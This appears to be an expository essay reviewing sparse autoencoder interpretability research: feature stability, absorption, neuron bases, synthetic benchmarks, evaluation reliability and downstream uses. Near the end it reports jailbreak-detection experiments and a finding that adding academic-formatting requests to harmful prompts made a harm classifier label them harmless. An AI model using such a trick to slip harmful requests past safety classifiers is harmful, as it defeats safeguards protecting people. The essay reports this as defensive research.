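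These low figures come from TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the largest activations for each token. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, the kind Huben and Anthropic used, agreed more across seeds. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a large difference. It calls a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. On GPT-2, with 16,384 features and about 60 active at a time, 81% of the L1 features were stable and 0.3% were unstable. For TopK, 52% were stable and 10% were unstable. However, the TopK SAE explained 89% of the variance in the activations, compared with 83% for the L1 SAE. Huben's worry about the seed therefore applies much less to the SAEs he was writing about than to the more accurate ones that followed.

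Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs in their main experiment and found that removing stable features, the ones that recur, damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, but automated descriptions could still score well. Recurrence therefore gives information about the model that a convincing label does not, which supports Huben's idea that recurring features are more likely to be real.

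Although the unstable features' individual directions changed from run to run, the smaller space they covered together stayed much the same, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, using 80 features in general directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but each of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane. This is the same obstacle as in Huben's 2023 explainer, where sparse recovery required small sets of feature directions to be linearly independent.

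The effect on predictions is also an average over ordinary text. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. A feature that matters only in rare, dangerous situations would have little effect on this average, so it could have a low impact in these tests and still be important for safety.

### A feature that misses its own examples

As a simple check on the bridge feature, Huben proposed searching a body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting how active the feature is each time the phrase appears. This would measure sensitivity, the probability that the feature is active when its concept is present. Templeton and colleagues had found sensitivity difficult to measure in general. They did a basic check by giving Claude the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature had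 the highest average activation each time. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only a few sentences that were entirely about the bridge.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested sensitivity with the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. In one SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, they found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most words they tried that start with S, but not on "short". The SAE had a separate feature for "short", which also contained some of the "starts with S" direction.

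Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model used the "starts with S" part of the "short" feature by switching the feature off. The model became much less able to give the word's first letter. When they first removed only the "starts with S" part, switching the feature off had almost no effect. They call this feature absorption, because the specific feature takes over part of the general feature's function.

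Absorption happens because it makes the SAE's activations sparser. When "starts with S" and "short" are both present, the SAE can activate one combined feature instead of two separate ones, just as it could use "French verb" instead of "French" and "verb". The general feature stays in the dictionary but doesn't activate where the specific one applies, much as Joseph Bloom had predicted when discussing Huben's Othello results.

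Chanin and colleagues showed the effect in a toy example with a general feature present 25% of the time and a specific one present 5% of the time, always together with the general one. The SAE's general feature had no false positives, but it was inactive whenever the specific one was present, so it missed 20% of its true cases. An alarm with this fault could have excellent specificity and still miss every instance of one type of dangerous behaviour.

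They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, so building a larger dictionary to find rare features may make the general features less reliable. Their method probably underestimates the problem, since it counts a case only when the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly takes its place. These findings are a good reason to run the check Huben proposed, though they don't show that Claude's bridge feature has such gaps.

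### SAE features and neurons

Huben also questioned Anthropic's claim that its features were different from the model's neurons. For 82% of the features they sampled, Templeton and colleagues found no neuron in the earlier layers whose activations correlated above 0.3 with the feature's. They described these features as having no strongly correlated neuron, but Huben thought 0.3 was remarkably high.

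He imagined comparing a feature with 240,000 neurons over 100,000 tokens. If all the activations were independent, the largest correlation would be about

√(2 ln 240,000 / 100,000) ≈ 0.016

and Huben's own simulation never reached 0.02. His formula for the number of neurons actually gives about 2.3 million, but that raises the result only to 0.017.

Both sides are partly right, because a correlation of 0.3 is far above chance but means that the neuron accounts for only 9% of the variance in the feature's activation. Independence is also an unrealistic baseline, because neurons and features respond to the same text and neurons add their outputs to the residual stream that the SAE reads. Templeton and colleagues compared features with their best-matching neurons by hand and found almost no resemblance in meaning.

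Interest in neurons has since revived. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supported this with evidence that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can predict their behaviour.

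Neuron sparsity may be less helpful in large models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" in response to two unrelated questions, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and one about who wrote the Gospel of John. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention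 "John". This illustrates Huben's point that a label based on activating text can mislead, although here the neuron has a clear effect that the label misses.

These results suggest that researchers gave up on neurons too early, but they don't settle the dispute about correlations, since a neuron can be understandable without resembling any SAE feature. Neurons avoid the problem of recurrence because they are fixed parts of the model and don't depend on an SAE's random seed. But an important concept may not have a neuron of its own. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, so someone looking for a particular fact would still have to work out which neurons to read together.

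## How should sparse autoencoders be tested, and what have later tests shown?

In October 2023, Huben wrote that interpretability measures could not settle whether to tie an SAE's weights. His own team and a team at Anthropic had just published SAE results on language models, and *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* lists how they judged their features. Both teams inspected features by hand, had a language model describe features and predict their activations, and edited activations along a feature to see how the model's output changed. Huben's team also looked for understandable connections between features in different layers and counted how many features it had to edit to change the model's behaviour on a task. Anthropic's team checked that its features were not simply neurons. It also had Claude judge from a feature's description whether the feature would make a given next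 token more likely.

All of these checks start from features the SAE has already found, so they reveal little about what it missed. Conjecture's tests on artificial data had shown that the training loss doesn't reveal this either. In June 2024, in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Huben wrote that there was "still no breakthrough" on a gold-standard measure of a dictionary's quality, and that Anthropic had mostly relied on the loss. He suggested telling Claude which features, such as "Albert Einstein" and "Canada", were most active on a token, and having it guess the token or topic. A bad guess might mean that the dictionary had no feature for something important in the text.

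Huben's main remedy was to test SAEs on problems where the correct features are already known, as he had with OthelloGPT. In late 2024 he tried this on a much simpler problem. He wrote that he lost sleep over the possibility that the interpretability of SAEs "is just an illusion", and hoped that such experiments would be a "training ground" for learning which SAE designs recover known features.

### Clusters of points

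Huben generated points on a plane in clusters that a person can see at a glance, and tested whether an SAE would learn one feature per cluster. He could not use the two coordinates directly, because a feature would then only measure how far a point lies in some direction, and that can't pick out a cluster surrounded by others. Instead, he chose 100 fixed "anchor" points and described each point p by its closeness to every anchor aᵢ:

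eᵢ(p) = exp(−d(p, aᵢ)² / 2σ²v)

Here d is distance, v is the variance of the anchors, and σ controls how far each anchor's influence reaches. The SAE had to reconstruct this list of 100 numbers. It had as many features as there were clusters, and only one could be active for each point. Training on 1,000 points took less than ten seconds on a laptop.

To score the result, Huben grouped the points by their active feature and measured how mixed the true labels were in each group:

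entropy of a group = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of the group that comes from true cluster c. He then averaged over the groups, weighted by size. A perfect result scores 0, and from looking at plots he took 0.1 as the limit for a correct one. A group scores about 0.1 if 2% of its points come from one other cluster, and 0.69 if it is an even mixture of two.

| Dataset | True clusters | Result |
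|---|---|---|
| Basic blobs | 5 round clusters | Nearly perfect in the median run |
| Random blobs | 10 ovals | Nearly perfect in the median run |
| Blob grid | 18 round clusters in a grid | Several clusters mostly right, several confused |
| Lollipops | 3 round clusters, 2 with a thin "stick" attached | Separated heads from sticks, but in the wrong place |

Huben later got good results on the grid too by using 1,000 anchors, adjusting σ, and assigning points with the decoder's weights instead of the encoder's. But he judged the settings for σ by their entropy, which requires the true labels, so the method could not be tuned this way on unlabelled data.

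He had also given the SAE the correct number of clusters. When he tried to find that number from the reconstruction loss, the loss levelled off at the correct number for the basic blobs but not for the other three datasets. The entropy score also depends on having the right number, because an SAE with many spare features could split every cluster into pieces and still score 0, as each piece would contain points from only one cluster.

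Huben listed other reasons for caution. All the data was artificial, he had not compared the SAE with standard clustering methods such as DBSCAN, and the encoding by anchors might be responsible for all of the success. He had less success with Anthropic-style SAEs and wasn't sure the method could work without the limit of one active feature. That limit makes the experiment a weak guide to language models, where the hard part is separating many features that are active together. The experiment does show that an SAE can find known groups in favourable conditions, which is more encouraging than the result of his Othello experiment.

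### Larger tests with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a much harder test of the same kind, *SynthSAEBench*. They generated activations from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features are far more common than others, and many belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature ("golden retriever") can be active only if a general one ("dog") is. They trained five types of SAE, each with 4,096 features, and scored each SAE feature as a classifier for the true feature it matched best.

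Matryoshka SAEs scored highest, with an average F1 of about 0.88. They must also reconstruct the activation using only the first part of their dictionary, so they tend to put general features there. Linear probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most common true features averaged 0.974. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstructions but matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed the data better but matched the true features less well.

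Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built their data to satisfy the assumptions behind SAEs, so they argue that an SAE that fails on it has little hope on a real model. That inference is fair, but they also conclude that the SAEs, rather than those assumptions, are the bottleneck. The experiment can't establish this for language models, where both could be at fault. They acknowledge that they don't know how many features a real model has or how strongly those features are correlated.

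The score of 0.88 also doesn't measure how many true features the SAE missed, which was what worried Huben most. It is an average over the features the SAE learned, and a dictionary of 4,096 features can't have a separate one for each of 16,384 true features. An SAE could score 1 and still lack three quarters of the true features.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They started from the true features and looked for the nearest learned direction to each. Their data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and they configured the SAEs with the correct number of features and the correct average number active. When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other types recovered almost none (one found 3 of the 3,200), even though they explained about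 67% of the variance.

In a more realistic version of the test, the most common features appeared about once in 16 examples and the rarest about once in 300,000. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, as Huben had guessed in 2023, but Korznikov and colleagues did not test the L1 SAEs that he and Anthropic used. When all features were equally common, the other three types failed on data that TopK could solve, so the choice of SAE can matter as much as the data.

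### Do the usual scores measure learning?

Korznikov and colleagues also tested the scores researchers use to evaluate SAEs on real models. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with SAEs prevented from learning properly. In one version, the dictionary directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder stayed random, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each feature. In a "soft-frozen" version, each dictionary direction could move only while its cosine similarity to its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more.

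The soft-frozen SAEs did almost as well as the ordinary ones. In the main comparison, they scored 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on predicting a concept from one feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing one fact about a subject without changing others. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

"Random" is too strong a word for the soft-frozen SAEs. A direction that starts perpendicular to a useful one can turn towards it until their similarity is 0.6. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the restriction leaves room for a lot of learning. The SAEs with fully frozen parts did clearly worse on some tests. They explained about 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE, and those with a frozen dictionary scored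 0.57–0.62 on editing facts, compared with 0.72–0.74. The most damaging result is on concept prediction, where an SAE with a frozen dictionary and an ordinary one both scored 0.70 in one setting. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

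In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, and two failed badly. One of these, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, such as that all doctors are men. It then measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers switch off the SAE features most related to gender. On synthetic data from SynthSAEBench, a perfect SAE made from the true features scored lower at the usual setting than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

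The other test, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether switching off the features for one class, such as a profession, damages a classifier for that class more than classifiers for related ones. At its usual setting, its scores barely correlated (−0.03) with how well the SAEs had recovered the true directions. When researchers switched off 500 features, SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B scored lower on both tests as their training went on.

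The most reliable test was a version of concept prediction that uses 113 datasets instead of the usual five. Repeating it on the same SAE changed the score by only about 0.002, but it still had trouble distinguishing variants of one SAE design. Chanin trained four such variants with three random seeds each, and on many of the tests a different variant scored best with each seed. This suggests that the tests were still too coarse in 2026 to settle most design choices as small as whether to tie the weights.

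### Practical tasks

Stephen Casper wanted SAEs to be tested against other methods on practical tasks. In *EIS XIII* (2024), a response to the same Anthropic paper that Huben discussed, Casper wrote that interpretability must be "useful and competitive in practical applications" to help with safety. Casper had made ten predictions about what the paper would achieve before it came out, and afterwards judged that it had met only three. Among other things, the paper lacked an experiment that used an SAE to make a list of changes to a model's behaviour, fixed in advance, and compared the results with those of other methods. Despite these criticisms, Casper did not think SAE research was misguided.

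Huben and Casper both wanted researchers to choose the target in advance, but they would have judged the result differently. An SAE with a feature for every important concept would pass Huben's test but would fail Casper's if a linear probe did the same job with fewer resources. An SAE that missed most concepts could still pass Casper's test if it were the best tool for one valuable task.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a test of Casper's kind, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts disguised by jailbreaks (wording meant to bypass a model's refusals). The team trained classifiers on about 4,000 examples, then tested them on different datasets with new jailbreaks. The researchers also included requests that looked harmful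 but weren't, such as an instruction to put a harmful sentence in capital letters. They expected classifiers based on a few SAE features to work better on the new data, because they would have less opportunity to learn irrelevant details.

The opposite happened, with an ordinary linear probe reaching an AUROC of about 0.999 on the new data. The best single SAE feature did worse, and classifiers using several SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar data but less reliable on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations helped, but not enough to match the linear probe. The SAEs' reconstructions also lost some of the information, since probes trained on them scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new data than probes trained on the original activations.

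SAEs did help the team clean up its data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only their harmless examples contained questions. Fixing this probably improved the linear probe as well, so the comparison understates what the SAEs contributed.

The team decided to make SAE research a lower priority but not to abandon it. Neel Nanda, a team member, said in the discussion that this experiment was only one reason. He also cited failures on several other tasks and a growing list of defects, including absorption, low sensitivity and "missing features", the last of which was Huben's central concern.

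The experiment itself is weaker evidence of missing features. Harmful intent is a called-shot target, and no single SAE feature captured it as well as a probe did. But Smith and colleagues say the model may not represent harmful intent as one basic concept, in which case the SAE could be working as intended. Joseph Bloom had made a similar objection to Huben's Othello result. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks added that even a perfect SAE might not give classifiers that generalise much better than ordinary probes.

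In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic report somewhat better results on a similar task. They trained classifiers to recognise prompts about biological weapons. When they used each feature's highest activation in the prompt, SAE features did about as well as raw activations, or slightly better, on prompts written by AI, but worse on prompts written by people. SAE features had the clearest advantage on prompts translated into other languages and encodings, with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations.

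These SAEs had an advantage because Bricken and colleagues trained them on extra biology text, much as Riggs had suggested to Huben. They also trained a classifier on only the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and it did about as well as one trained on the features. One explanation they give is that the L1 penalty makes features too weak, so a little of each feature is left out of the reconstruction. They didn't investigate further, and they asked readers to treat all the results as preliminary.

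The features were more useful for finding a flaw in the training data. One of them responded to instructions about academic formatting, which were more common in harmless prompts. Bricken and colleagues added such instructions, such as a request for an abstract and keywords, to 300 harmful prompts. The classifier then labeled almost all of them harmless, whether it used SAE features or raw activations. Phrases that the researchers had found by looking at the raw activations worked much less well.

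### Discovering unknown concepts

In the successes with flawed datasets, nobody had been looking for the question marks or academic formatting that the SAEs found. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, which appeared at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, that SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for detecting known ones or making a model talk about them. There are good alternatives when the concept is already known. A linear probe can detect it using everything in the activation, while an SAE may lose some of that information, and asking is usually the easiest way to get a model to mention it.

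Their main examples are a study by Movva and colleagues of what makes people click on news headlines, and Anthropic's work on how Claude writes rhymes. In the headline study, the researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the text, picked out the features that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE. In the rhyming study, after Claude wrote a line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before Claude began the next line, which ended with that word. Further experiments confirmed that Claude had planned the rhyme.

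Peng and colleagues point out that unreliable features do less harm in this kind of work, because once an SAE has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for it directly and check whether the pattern holds without using the SAE again. This check catches wrong suggestions, but it can't reveal a concept the SAE has no feature for. Such gaps may not matter to someone who wants a few good ideas about headlines, but they matter a lot for another use Peng and colleagues propose, finding out what undesirable behaviours a language model has. An SAE could reveal several that nobody expected and still miss the most dangerous one, so Huben's concern applies to discovery too whenever researchers need a complete list.

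Marks described a use that doesn't fit neatly on either side of the divide: sometimes people know which concept they care about but can't train a probe for it, because they can't get labelled examples that isolate it. For example, they might know that a classifier for professions relies on gender but have no data that separates the two. Marks and colleagues had shown that a person could pick out the SAE features related to gender and remove them. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well on that task, and one commenter doubted that the problem would arise often in practice. If it does, called-shot features matter most there, because people can't use a probe instead when the SAE lacks the feature.

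Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who created SynthSAEBench with Chanin, thinks the reaction against SAEs has become "an overcorrection". In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, he admits that SAEs leave about 20% of the variance unexplained and didn't help his own research. He still considers them the best attempt so far to break a model's activations into concepts, and believes nobody can fully understand how language models think without doing this. He suggests letting an SAE use earlier tokens to decide which features are active, or replacing the assumption that concepts are directions. Neither proposal has results yet, but if they work, SAEs should get closer to the 0.974 that labelled probes already reach on SynthSAEBench.
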